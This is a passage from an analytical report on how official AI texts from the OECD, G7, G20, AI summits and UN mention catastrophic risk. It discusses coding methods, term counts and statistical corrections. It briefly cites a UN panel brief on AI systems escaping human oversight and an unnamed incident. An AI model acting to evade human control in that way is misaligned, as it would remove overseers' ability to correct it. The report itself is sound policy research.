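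Many of the documents in the collection never took effect. Of those that the MIT team's model classified as hard law (binding rules or proposals for them), 43% had become law and 46% were defunct, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A bill that one member of Congress introduced and nobody voted on counts as much in the collection as a statute. Such a bill is evidence of what one legislator wanted to address, whereas a G7 statement had to satisfy seven governments.

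### Open-ended themes and policy scores

A language model can also create the categories as it reads. The Cambridge team behind the dataset of 714 documents first tried this with a customised version of ChatGPT on 63 UN policy documents and press releases from 2017 to March 2024 (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024, *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*). The model gave each relevant piece of text a short label and a supporting quotation, then grouped the labels and picked out those on AI. The researchers developed the final themes themselves.

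The model produced over 700 labels, about 11 per document, including "AI Serving Global Good", "AI's Dual Potential" and "Regulation of Autonomous Weapons". Such labels are useful for finding subjects that a codebook should cover, but they are a poor basis for measuring a trend. If the model labels one warning "AI safety" and a similar one "existential concerns", counting either label won't show how often the danger came up. A fixed codebook avoids this problem, and Turobov and colleagues note that ChatGPT may be better at applying given categories than at inventing them.

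The quotations need checking too. One begins "The Secretary-General explores the implications of artificial intelligence", which reads like a catalogue description of a report rather than a sentence from it.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores how strongly a policy proposal reflects each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Experts helped design the rubrics, and users can see how each one works. The scores don't measure whether a proposal would succeed. Catastrophic risk has no score of its own, so a bill on crash tests for self-driving cars could presumably score as high on safety as one on losing control of AI.

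The paper is more relevant for comparing commercial language models with a model that the team had calibrated to its rubrics. Carvão and colleagues concluded that the commercial models understated differences that the rubrics revealed, and they warn that answers vary with the prompt and the model. But the calibrated model has its makers' assumptions built in, so a commercial model's answer isn't necessarily wrong when it differs, and only comparison with careful human coding can show whether it is.

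### How wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much these choices matter. They used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then tested hypotheses on the labels. They reached the wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three with the best models available to them, and for about half with small models. They call it "LLM hacking" when the researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. This can happen by accident, but they found it was also easy to do on purpose, because trying a few models and some rewordings of the prompt was enough to make almost anything look statistically significant.

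Baumann and colleagues found fewer wrong conclusions with better models, and today's models are better than the ones they tested. But even highly accurate models led to some wrong conclusions, most likely where the real difference was small. Yearly changes in the number of catastrophic-risk passages are likely to be small too, so a handful of wrong labels can be as large as the change being measured.

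As with search terms, errors that differ between groups of documents distort the results most. If a model marks a risk as covered wherever a text uses governance language, as MIT's did, then a body whose texts become more bureaucratic will appear to have become more worried.

### Correcting the total with a hand-coded sample

People can correct a model's total without reading every passage. Suppose a model reads 1,000 passages and flags 120 (12%) as warnings of catastrophic risk from AI. Coders who can't see the model's labels then read a random sample of 200. The model flagged 24 of these (12%) and the coders flag 16 (8%), so the model's share is four percentage points too high.

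corrected share = model's share of all passages + (coders' share of the sample − model's share of the sample)

This gives 12% + (8% − 12%) = 8%, or about 80 passages. Multiplying by precision and dividing by recall would also give 80 here, but the subtraction still works when the model flags nothing, because the estimate is then the coders' share of the sample.

Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei (2023) developed a general version, called design-based supervised learning, which also works for regressions and other comparisons. "Design-based" means that it relies on how the researcher drew the sample. The model's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as the human labels are right and the researcher knows each passage's chance of selection, which rules out a sample of passages that somebody picked because they seemed interesting.

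How much the model helps depends on whether it flags the same passages as the coders, and the totals of 24 and 16 don't show that. The intervals in this table allow for the sample being a fifth of all passages.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, if the model also flagged all 16 of the coders' passages | 8% | 5.6% to 10.4% |
| Corrected, if it flagged only 10 of the 16 | 8% | 4.1% to 11.9% |
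| Hand-coded sample alone, ignoring the model | 8% | 4.6% to 11.4% |

In the second row, the simple correction is less precise than discarding the model's labels. Such a wide interval also makes real changes harder to detect, and Baumann and colleagues found that common statistical corrections largely traded fewer false discoveries for more missed true ones.

When relevant passages are rare, coders often do better to read a larger share of the flagged passages than of the rest. They might read all 120 flagged passages and a random 100 of the other 880. If they confirm 75 in the first group and find one missed warning in the second, that warning represents 8.8 passages, so the estimate is 75 + 8.8, or about 84. A second missed warning would raise the estimate to about 93, so the coders should take particular care over the unflagged passages.

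The correction, like the estimate of recall, needs a separate sample for each period, and an analyst comparing the G7 with the UN also needs one for each body. Negotiated texts are usually easier to code by hand than with a model. Two people can code the whole Bletchley Declaration in less time than it takes to set up the correction. Models are more useful for OECD staff reports and General Assembly speeches.

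### Topic models and scaling

A topic model, one of two older methods that need no codebook, finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "safety", "testing" and "standards", and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. It can show, for instance, that an intergovernmental body's texts have moved from ethics towards infrastructure. But a term that occurs three times in a corpus has almost no influence on the groups, and researchers commonly remove very rare words before running the model. "Extinction" may therefore be removed, or be placed in a broad safety topic with terms such as "seat belts" and "product recalls".

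Turobov and colleagues checked ChatGPT's labels against a topic model. This can confirm the broad themes, but both methods can find the same themes and still miss the only warning in a long report.

Scaling methods place documents along a line according to how often they use different words. Some define the line with reference texts whose positions the analyst supplies, such as a strongly cautious speech and a strongly optimistic one. Others base it on the largest difference in vocabulary across the documents, which in a corpus of UN and G7 texts might well be between development and security. Removing the word "catastrophic" from the Bletchley Declaration would barely change the declaration's position on that line.

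## Trends in OECD, G7, G20 and AI summit texts

Core-list terms are very rare in the AI texts that governments negotiate. Of the texts fully counted in the table below, only the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 contains one, "catastrophic". The broad list adds six hits, all in texts from 2023 and 2024.

"No count" marks a text that belongs in the series but still needs a full count. A dash marks a missing length.

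| Date | Text | Kind | Words | Core-list hits | Additional broad-list hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD** | | | | | |
| May 2019 | Recommendation on AI | Negotiated | — | No count | No count |
| May 2024 | Revised Recommendation | Negotiated | — | No count | No count |
| Nov 2024 | Study of future AI risks | Expert | — | No count | No count |
| **G7** | | | | | |
| May 2023 | Hiroshima communiqué | Leaders | About 19,000 | No count; 0 in its AI commitments | No count; 0 in its AI commitments |
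| Oct 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | Voluntary code for AI developers | — | 0 | 1 |
| June 2024 | Apulia communiqué | Leaders | 19,795 | No count; 0 in its AI commitments | No count; 0 in its AI commitments |
| June 2025 | Kananaskis statement on AI | Leaders | 1,804 | 0 | 0 |
| May 2026 | Paris digital declaration | Ministers | About 2,600 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2026 | Évian statement on growth | Leaders | 1,299 | 0 | 0 |
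| June 2026 | Évian call on minors online | Leaders | 1,011 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2026 | Évian statement on geopolitics | Leaders | 725 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2026 | Six other Évian texts | Leaders | 6,126 | No count | No count |
| **G20** | | | | | |
| 2019–2025 | Seven leaders' declarations, Osaka to Johannesburg | Leaders | — | No count | No count |
| Sept 2026 | Chapel Hill statement | Ministers | About 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
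| **AI summits** | | | | | |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration | 1,135 | 1 | 2 |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers | — | 0 | 3 |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | Summit declaration | — | No count | No count |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Summit declaration | About 900 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the terms added to the broad list came from texts written in 2023 and 2024, so the list could miss newer wordings for the same dangers. Reading the later texts in full mostly rules this out. None of the counted texts from 2025 and 2026 warns about losing control of AI in any wording, although one mentions the misuse of AI to develop weapons.

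A count of zero in 2026 is evidence of a decline only if earlier texts of the same kind contained the terms, as earlier AI summit texts did. The G7's one match on the broad list is in a 2023 document for companies, and its leaders' texts on AI seem to have had few or no matches throughout. The OECD and G20 have no earlier counts for comparison.

### The OECD

Even a complete count could not show a yearly trend for the OECD. Its main negotiated text on AI dates from 2019, and governments kept most of the wording when they revised it in 2024, so the two versions are closer to one observation than two.

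The search terms may also miss relevant changes in the texts. Under the 2024 version of the OECD AI Principles, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This provision concerns keeping control of AI, but its wording matches neither list of search terms.

The expert study came out six months after the revision and is likely to contain more risk terms than a short set of principles. Plotting all three documents on one trend line would therefore probably make the OECD seem to have become much more worried during 2024.

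### G7 leaders and ministers

G7 leaders issued a single communiqué of 19,795 words at Apulia in 2024, but nine documents totalling 6,140 words at Kananaskis in 2025 and another nine totalling 9,161 words at Évian in 2026 (Kirton 2026, *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*). An analyst comparing "the G7 communiqué" from year to year therefore has to decide whether to count one document or nine.

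G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023) follows the older format, covering AI alongside subjects from Ukraine and nuclear disarmament to plastic pollution and shipping emissions. The Kananaskis statement, G7 (2025), is the easiest leaders' text to measure because it is devoted to AI. It contains no terms from either list. "Risk" appears once, in a sentence about developing countries that fear "disruption and exclusion" from the technology. The leaders instead used "negative externalities" four times, twice in connection with energy. Economists use the term for costs that fall on other people.

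The Évian summit shows that a text may reveal little about what leaders discussed. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that three days before the summit opened, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, citing national security. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then joined the leaders for a session on access to such models and on threats including cyberterrorism. AI executives had never before attended a G7 working session of this kind.

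The G7 leaders published about 106 words on AI in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the "potential risks arising from artificial intelligence" as well as its opportunities, and asked cyber experts to share information about the most capable models. At Bletchley's rate of core-list hits, a passage of that length would have a 91% chance of containing none. The statement uses "risk" nine times, once about AI and otherwise about trade imbalances, quantum computing and other economic matters.

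In their call on protecting minors online, the G7 leaders also recognised risks to children from conversational AI. The statement on geopolitical issues, G7 (2026), does not mention AI. A search for "AI" would find nothing in any of the three texts, because the leaders always wrote "artificial intelligence" in full. The Seoul and Hiroshima texts use "AI" instead, so a search needs both forms.

Kirton's assessment of the Évian summit, published on the same website as the G7's documents, calls climate change an "existential threat". If it were mistakenly counted as a G7 text, it would add a core-list match for a summit whose own statements on growth, minors and geopolitics contain none.

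G7 ministers came closer to describing extreme risk than the leaders did. Meeting in Paris in May 2026, the digital and technology ministers recognised in G7 (2026) that malicious actors may misuse AI, including to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". Neither list catches this passage, for the same reason that both missed similar ones in the Seoul statement and the Hiroshima code. The 2023 code also named nuclear risks, which the 2026 declaration leaves out. The ministers did not say how much harm such weapons might do, or mention AI systems escaping control.

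A summary can introduce a term that the original lacks. The UK Government's notice about the declaration, G7 (2026), lists "AI safety" as the first of its four subjects, but the ministers' heading is "Promoting Secure AI". The ministers used the word "safety" four times, each time about children online.

### Promises about risk

The best-known figures on the G7 come from Kirton's research group at the University of Toronto. Kirton counts 24 AI commitments from the 2018 Charlevoix summit and classes 21 of them (88%) as dealing with risks. The corresponding figure for the 2025 Kananaskis summit is eight (17%).

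The totals are slightly uncertain. Kirton gives the 2025 total as 47 in one sentence and 49 in the next, and the numbered list has 48 entries. The share is 16% or 17% with any of these totals, so the discrepancy hardly matters. For 2018, the list has 23 entries instead of 24.

More importantly, "risk" has a very broad meaning in this coding. It includes privacy and bias. The eight commitments from 2025 also cover intellectual property, preparing workers for AI and the effects of energy use, but none concerns a catastrophe. Two of the eight are nearly identical sentences, one in the statement and the other in its annex.

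The coding also seems to have been stricter in 2025. Kirton classes eight of the 24 commitments from 2018 as promoting gender equality. Two of the eight are about bias and stereotypes, which are easy to see as risks. The other six are promises on training, jobs, investment and women's role in developing AI, but at least three of them must also count as risk commitments, since only three of the 24 did not. In 2025, a promise to encourage girls to study science and technology counts towards gender equality but not risk.

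Even with consistent coding, the share would have fallen because the total number of commitments doubled to 47. If leaders had again made 21 commitments about risk in 2025, those would have been 45% of the total.

Searching for the word "risk" in the commitments that Kirton reprints gives a different history.

| Summit | AI commitments | Classed as dealing with risks | Contain the word "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
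| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 (23 in the list) | 21 | 4 |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | No figure | 0 |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | No figure | 5 |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 47 or 49 (48 in the list) | 8 | 0 |

All four uses of "risk" from 2018 refer to people "at risk" of being left behind or left out, mainly because they lack skills. The word was most common at Apulia, where leaders promised, for example, to "manage the risks" of AI and to work towards a shared understanding of risk management. Kirton's comparison of 2018 with 2025 omits that summit.

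Between the Charlevoix and Hiroshima summits, from 2019 to 2022, G7 leaders made only two commitments on AI, one in 2019 and one in 2021. These are too few to show whether the fall from 88% to 17% was steady.

None of the reprinted AI commitments from 2018 to 2025 contains a core-list term. The fall from 88% to 17% may mean that leaders promised less about privacy, bias and other everyday harms. Leaders cannot have dropped a promise to prevent extinction, because the 2018 commitments contain no such promise.

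### When share and volume move in opposite directions

The same research group measures how much leaders write about digital matters, including AI. In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott counts 3,927 words on these matters in 2023, or 13% of the summit's total, and 2,157 in 2025, or 43%. The count fell by 45% while the share more than tripled.

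The digital share rose because the total number of words shrank much faster than the number of digital words. Scott's percentages imply a total of about 30,000 words in 2023 and 5,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure apparently leaves out the chair's summary from Kananaskis. Including it would raise the total to 6,132 words, by Kirton's count, and lower the digital share to 35%.

Of Scott's two measures, the share is better for judging how prominent the subject was at a summit, and the volume is better for judging how much leaders said about it. Scott describes 2025 as having "the most" and 2023 as having the highest number of words, which makes sense only if "the most" refers to the share.

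The shorter format also affects the rates of risk terms. Suppose that leaders had used "catastrophic" about AI once at each summit.

| Invented example: one hit at each summit | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per 1,000 words of all summit text | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Hits per 1,000 words on digital topics | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The first rate rises sixfold and the second almost doubles, although the leaders issued one warning each time. With so few hits, the raw count is more informative than either rate.

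Commitments show a similar effect. Bitter writes that the digital share of G7 commitments had grown at each summit since 2009 until it fell at Évian, but Kirton's figures show earlier falls, from 9% in 2016 to 6% in 2017 and from 8% in 2023 to 7% in 2024. The share then rose to 47% in 2025. Leaders made 70 digital commitments that year, up from 33 in 2024, but they also cut their commitments on all subjects from 465 to 149. If the total had stayed at 465, the digital share would have been 15%.

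The choice of dates also affects the counts. Scott points out that the 2023 word count would have been higher if the Hiroshima AI Process had started at the May summit instead of in October. A series limited to summit documents leaves out the code of conduct, which contains the only broad-list hit among the fully counted G7 texts.

### The G20

G20 leaders have published a declaration after each summit from Osaka in 2019 to Johannesburg in 2025, but at least the latest one contains little about AI. Kirton counts five AI commitments among the 195 from Johannesburg, or under 3%, and describes most of them as unambitious and focused on Africa. With so little text on AI, a lack of core-list terms would be unsurprising whatever the leaders thought about extreme risk.

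The ministers' statement from Chapel Hill, published by the G20 in September 2026, is mostly about emerging technologies, so the absence of core-list terms is more informative. At Bletchley's rate, a 2,000-word text would still have about a 17% chance of containing none, but the rest of the statement's vocabulary also suggests little attention to such dangers. "Risk" appears four times. Two uses concern supply chains, one describes "risk-based" approaches to deploying technology, and the last is a general aim of "protecting our peoples from risks". "Safety" appears once, in a list of the product data that AI could help trading partners compare. The ministers usually describe AI as "secure and trustworthy", a phrase they use six times.

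At the G20 digital economy ministers' meeting in Cape Town in September 2025, participants reaffirmed the importance of "building safety, resilience, security and trust", according to the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025). That was a chair's statement about digital development in general, issued under a South African presidency, whereas the Chapel Hill text was a consensus statement issued under an American one. Including "safety" in a list of general aims is also much weaker than warning about catastrophe. The comparison is evidence of a change in vocabulary between the two meetings, but it doesn't establish a retreat from 2025 or show whether the G20 ever warned of extreme risk.

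The Chapel Hill meeting also produced companion texts that analysts should count separately. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) recommends policies that promote innovation and private investment. Another text (G20, 2026) sets out the AI Prosperity Objectives, which focus on giving workers and students the skills to benefit from AI.

The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the hosts planned to present the Carolina Principles to G20 leaders for formal adoption at the Miami summit. The summit is due on 14–15 December 2026, after the data series ends. If leaders adopt the principles unchanged, the same words will count twice, as a ministerial text in September and as agreed language in a leaders' text in December.

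### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summit texts are the only series in the table whose count visibly falls. Across both lists, the Bletchley Declaration has three hits, the Seoul Ministerial Statement three and the New Delhi Declaration none.

This does not fit well with the "gradual shift" that CEPA describes, in which Seoul already moved the discussion beyond the leading AI laboratories and towards the use of AI across the economy. That may be true of the summit as a whole, but the ministers there described how AI might escape human oversight in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration did, even though they avoided the word "catastrophic". On this evidence, the language of extreme risk lasted until May 2024 and disappeared within the next 21 months.

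The Paris statement of February 2025 would narrow that down, but there is no count for it. It also had different supporters from the New Delhi text, which the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed a year later. Kirton records that neither country accepted the Paris statement, though 62 countries, the European Union and the African Union did.

The New Delhi text, as published by the AI Impact Summit, contains neither "risk" nor "safety", as CEPA correctly notes. It also doesn't contain "safe", "harm", "threat" or "danger". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about 900 words, mostly to describe platforms, principles and guidance that countries can choose to use.

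The disappearance of "risk" is much stronger evidence of a change than the disappearance of "catastrophic". A text as long as the New Delhi Declaration would have a 45% chance of containing no core-list term even if its drafters were as inclined to use one as Bletchley's were. But "risk" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration, so its absence from a text almost as long is very unlikely to be due to chance. The clearest fall is therefore in a word that covers every kind of danger, from biased software to human extinction.

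One sentence from the first summit seems to reappear, reworded, in the New Delhi text. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

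## Trends in United Nations texts and speeches

The UN publishes texts negotiated by its member states, findings from its experts and statements by individual governments, so it is the best place to see whether the three differ. Combining their term counts would hide any differences. In September 2026, most delegations in the General Assembly talked about AI, and a UN panel published a brief about losing control of it. But the Global Digital Compact, the main AI text that the same governments negotiated two years earlier, contains no core-list term.

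### Existential risk before the AI resolutions

*Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) contains the earliest directly relevant count, which covers discussion of threats to human civilisation or survival in UN Digital Library documents. Of 97 mentions of existential risks, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson describe mention of other existential risks, and of existential risk as a general category, as scant.

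The remaining 30 mentions cover all other subjects, from AI and engineered organisms to supervolcanoes. AI therefore accounts for at most 31% of the library's mentions of existential risk, so counting them all as warnings about AI would be wrong in most cases.

Boyd and Wilson infer that the UN was paying too little attention to these threats. They urge member states to seek action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, comparable to existing efforts on nuclear war and near-Earth objects. The count supports this less strongly than it appears to, because an organisation can work on a danger without calling it existential. For example, a search for "existential" would miss a document on tracking asteroids that uses only the term "near-Earth objects". The 69% is also a share of one pooled total, so it doesn't show a trend and can mix governments' words with those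 of experts and staff.

The figure is still a useful baseline because it predates all of the UN's main AI texts. It also fits the Pact for the Future, which four years later again specifically named only nuclear war as an existential threat.

By 2026, people at the UN were using "existential" for more things. In *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*, Shang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the Assembly held a high-level meeting on the existential threats posed by sea-level rise during that year's General Debate, the annual series of speeches by world leaders. Days before the session opened, Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An analyst comparing the three dangers would have to count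 Guterres's phrase once for each, because it is an equally valid hit for AI, climate change and inequality.

### The three series

"No count" and the dash mean the same as in the table for the other bodies.

| Date | Text | Kind | Words | Core-list hits | Additional broad-list hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negotiated texts** | | | | | |
| Mar 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on trustworthy AI | Resolution | — | No count | No count |
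| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on AI capacity | Resolution | — | No count | No count |
| Sept 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Annex to a resolution | — | 0 | No count |
| Aug 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the AI panel | Resolution | — | No count | No count |
| **Expert texts** | | | | | |
| Dec 2023 | High-level Advisory Body's interim report | Expert | — | No count | No count |
| Sept 2024 | High-level Advisory Body's final report | Expert | — | No count | No count |
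| July 2026 | AI panel's Preliminary Report | Expert | — | No count | No count |
| Sept 2026 | AI panel's brief on losing human control | Expert | — | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| **Speeches** | | | | | |
| Sept 2023 | General Debate: AI passages of 25 speakers | Speeches | About 5,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Sept 2025 | Guterres to the Security Council | Speech | About 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Sept 2025 | Yoshua Bengio to the Security Council | Expert's speech | About 1,300 | 1 | 2 |
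| Sept 2026 | General Debate: 194 statements | Speeches | — | No count | No count |
| Sept 2026 | Security Council briefing on frontier AI | Speeches | — | No count | No count |

### Negotiated texts

The Compact's zero is weaker evidence than it seems. If the three pages of its section on AI hold around 1,200 words, a section whose drafters were as inclined to use core-list terms as Bletchley's would still have a 35% chance of containing none. The Compact's other sections add little to this evidence. The United Nations summary of its aims includes a "safe and secure digital space", for instance, where "safe" describes the internet and not AI systems. (The three core-list hits elsewhere in the same resolution don't name AI.)

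Even with full counts, the three resolutions would make a poor time series because each has a different purpose. A warning about catastrophe would be on topic in 78/265 but less so in 78/311, so a zero in 78/265 would be somewhat informative. Resolution 79/325 sets up new bodies and is largely about appointments and reporting lines. A zero there would not be informative and could mislead, since governments used that resolution to create the panel that later wrote about losing control.

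### Expert texts

Guterres told the General Assembly in September 2023 that he would appoint a High-level Advisory Body on AI that month, with recommendations due by the end of the year. The advisory body's job was to advise on how to govern AI, while the scientific panel's is to assess the science. A rise in risk terms between the advisory body's final report in 2024 and the panel's first report in 2026 could therefore reflect new evidence about AI, different authors or a different assignment.

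The panel's Preliminary Report is a fairer comparison with the two earlier reports than the September brief, because all three reports are broad and the brief covers a single danger. The brief's title contains "losing human control", which is on the core list, and "misalignment", which is on the broad list. The title alone has as many core-list hits as all the fully counted negotiated texts of the OECD, G7, G20 and AI summits combined. But a brief on this subject has to name it repeatedly, so its rate per 1,000 words would reflect the choice of subject more than the strength of the warning.

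The panel's judgement is more informative than its vocabulary. According to the headline of its press release, the key risk factors for loss of control "came together" in 2026. The panel is judging that the conditions for the danger now exist, not estimating the probability of a disaster. It also considers worse outcomes than the Hugging Face incident possible with more capable agents. A coder using the codebook would record loss of control as the risk and the panel as asserting it, but should not enter "catastrophe" merely because the title mentions losing control.

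### From five delegations to 128

In his closing remarks at the 2026 General Debate, Assembly president Khalilur Rahman said that 128 delegations had raised artificial intelligence. Four years earlier, he said, only five had. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), which republished the UN News report, puts the number of speakers at 194, so about two thirds mentioned AI. More delegations spoke about it than about climate change or human rights.

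Shang and the Center on International Cooperation repeat the figures but do not independently confirm them. Shang was reporting the same closing remarks, and the Center links to the UN News article. None of the three accounts describes the counting method.

The counting method can slightly change the total, because a person or program has to decide whether to include borderline cases such as a passing reference to "emerging technologies", a speech on autonomous weapons, or one that calls AI "super intelligence". UN Geneva (2023) described how staff in the Department of Global Communications used AI to analyse all the speeches from that September's debate, by 178 leaders and ministers, and found climate, development and peace to be the universal concerns. If staff used similar software in 2026 but took the 2022 figure from an older manual search, the two numbers would not be strictly comparable.

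Digital Watch, an observatory run by the diplomacy organisation Diplo, follows the debate each year, and its reports support the low starting point. *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022) found that 91 countries and the European Union raised digital issues. It describes the Philippines as calling for legal rules against weaponising AI and Rwanda as seeing potential for AI in peacebuilding and counter-terrorism. *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78* (2023) reported that "only a few countries", such as these two, had mentioned AI the year before. This is consistent with a count of five but doesn't confirm it.

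Starting in 2022 makes the growth look more sudden, because that year's debate was the last before the release of ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) counted 39 speeches featuring AI the following September and attributed the rise mainly to the chatbot. Guterres recalled in 2023 that when he mentioned AI in 2017, only two other leaders "even uttered the term". According to Just Security, wars, humanitarian emergencies, climate and development dominated the leaders' week in 2024, but AI was also a key topic.

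| Debate | Speakers or delegations mentioning AI | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3, including Guterres | Guterres |
| 2022 | 5 | Rahman |
| 2023 | 39 | Digital Watch |
| 2026 | 128 | Rahman |

These counts come from three sources, so small differences between years mean little. It is also unclear which speeches to count, even within Digital Watch's own work. The AI highlights in its *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023) name 41 speakers, two more than its published total, perhaps because some of them discussed only autonomous weapons. China is not among the 41, although Vice President Han Zheng said that the UN should be the main channel for creating a widely accepted AI governance framework. Errors of this size cannot explain the rise from five to 128.

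The number of speakers who mention a topic does not show how much of the debate it took up. In 2023, 94 speakers covered digital themes, but Digital Watch calculated that digital technology made up only 2.51% of the language in the speeches. Similarly, 128 delegations can mention AI without discussing it at length, and that count does not measure concern about extreme risk. The UN News report describes the main questions as control, accountability and equitable access, and Rahman concluded that a few countries and companies must not control the technologies that shape everyone's future. A search for "control" would find this concern about monopoly along with any fear of losing control to machines.

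### The General Debate Corpus

Readers can replace these second-hand totals with a proper count by using the UN General Debate Corpus. *Words to unite nations* (2024), the article that introduced the complete version of the corpus, describes more than 10,000 speeches dating back to 1946 from 202 countries, some of which no longer exist. It also presents the corpus's search and visualisation tools. On the corpus's website, *UN Speeches*, readers can look up speeches by word, topic, country or year. They can easily test the 2022 figure there by searching for both "artificial intelligence" and "AI" and checking each hit.

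The first release of the UN General Debate Corpus covered 1970 to 2014. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) explains that the speeches came from the UN's web pages and library system, and that those from before 1992 needed text recognition because they survive only as poor images of typewritten pages. A series on AI that starts in 2019 avoids that problem but is still affected by translation, because the corpus uses the official English version of every speech given in another language.

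The average speech in that release had 123 sentences. A delegation that spent one sentence of such a speech on AI, less than 1% of the total, would count towards the 128 just as much as one that spent a third of its speech on it. Counting the sentences or words about AI per country would distinguish the two.

In an earlier, broader study of these speeches, *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) identified the main development topics that countries raised from 1970 to 2016 and examined which country characteristics were associated with the choice of topics. The same approach could show what kinds of government talk about AI. It would be less suitable for studying "extinction", which is too rare to form its own topic.

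Any share calculated from the corpus also needs a denominator that matches it. The corpus is built around the 193 member states, but 194 delegations spoke in 2026, so at least one must have represented a non-member, such as the Holy See. Guterres opens the debate but does not speak for a delegation, so a count of governments should exclude him.

### Who named the extreme risks in 2023

The AI passages of 25 speakers in the 2023 debate (Guterres, the Holy See and 23 member states) give an idea of how often speakers who mention AI also mention catastrophe. The passages contain four uses of core-list terms, in three speeches. Reading them for meaning adds a fourth speech, Israel's. Digital Watch lists a fifth country, St Vincent and the Grenadines, which is not among the 25.

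| Country | Relevant wording | Core-list hits | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "extinction"; "losing control" | 2 | Warns |
| Monaco | AI as one of the "existential threats" | 1 | Warns, without saying how AI could be existential |
| Malta | "a coming catastrophe" | 1 | Rejects the fear |
| Israel | Machines that "could eventually control humans" | 0 | Warns, but with a "perhaps" |
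| St Vincent and the Grenadines | Existential threats from sources including AI | Needs checking | Warns |

The British speech is the clearest. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, quoted the statement by AI scientists and others that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Although he was quoting others, he went on to say that governments ignore this expert consensus at their citizens' peril, so a coder should treat the warning as his too. He also spoke of "misalignment", the only hit in the 25 passages that is on the broad list but not the core list. His speech accounts for about a third of the words in those passages and half of the core-list hits.

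Malta's hit comes from a speech that argued against alarm. Prime Minister Robert Abela complained of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over" and urged leaders not to fear AI as a catastrophe. Digital Watch's summary still lists him under the heading "Existential threat?" and quotes only an earlier passage, in which he said that society can seem to have "lost control". A coder who read only the summary would probably record Abela as worried.

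The same list leaves out Monaco, although Prince Albert II explicitly placed AI among existential threats. For St Vincent and the Grenadines, "existential" is outside the quotation marks, so it could be Digital Watch's word. Determining whether it counts as a hit would require checking the speech.

Guterres came close to the subject, without using any listed term, when he warned that generative AI may lead "into more danger than we can control". Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, later quoted that sentence in a speech and applied it especially to war. Adding "danger than we can control" to the broad list would produce two hits from one remark, although the two speakers had rather different dangers in mind.

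The overlap between lists gives a rough idea of how many speakers both could have missed. The 25 passages and Digital Watch's heading each yield four countries that addressed the danger, whether to warn of it or dismiss it, and three countries are on both. Ecologists use the same situation to estimate animal populations, by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 4 × 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3

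The two lists already contain five countries between them, so this estimate suggests that few others remain to be found. But it is probably too low. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a speaker more likely to be on the other, but a vivid speech like Dowden's would attract anyone compiling either list.

Excluding Malta, four countries warned of an existential danger or of machines taking control, about 10% of the 39 speeches in which Digital Watch found AI mentioned. At the same rate, 13 of the 128 delegations would have given such a warning in 2026. The number of warnings would have more than tripled, but speakers who raised AI would have been no more likely than before to raise extreme risk. There would have to be clearly more than 13 warnings in 2026 to show that governments had become more concerned about catastrophe in particular, and were not just talking more about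 AI.

### The Security Council

Security Council debates are another source of speeches. Governments choose narrower topics for them, and the Council often invites experts to brief it before members speak.

At the meeting on AI on 24 September 2025, Guterres's opening speech of about 800 words contained no term from either list. He used "human control" three times, each time about weapons or the use of force, and said that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". Yoshua Bengio, who spoke next, used one core-list term, "loss of human control", once, and used "misalignment" twice. The other expert, Yejin Choi, used none of the terms and spoke mainly about making AI smaller, cheaper and more widely available.

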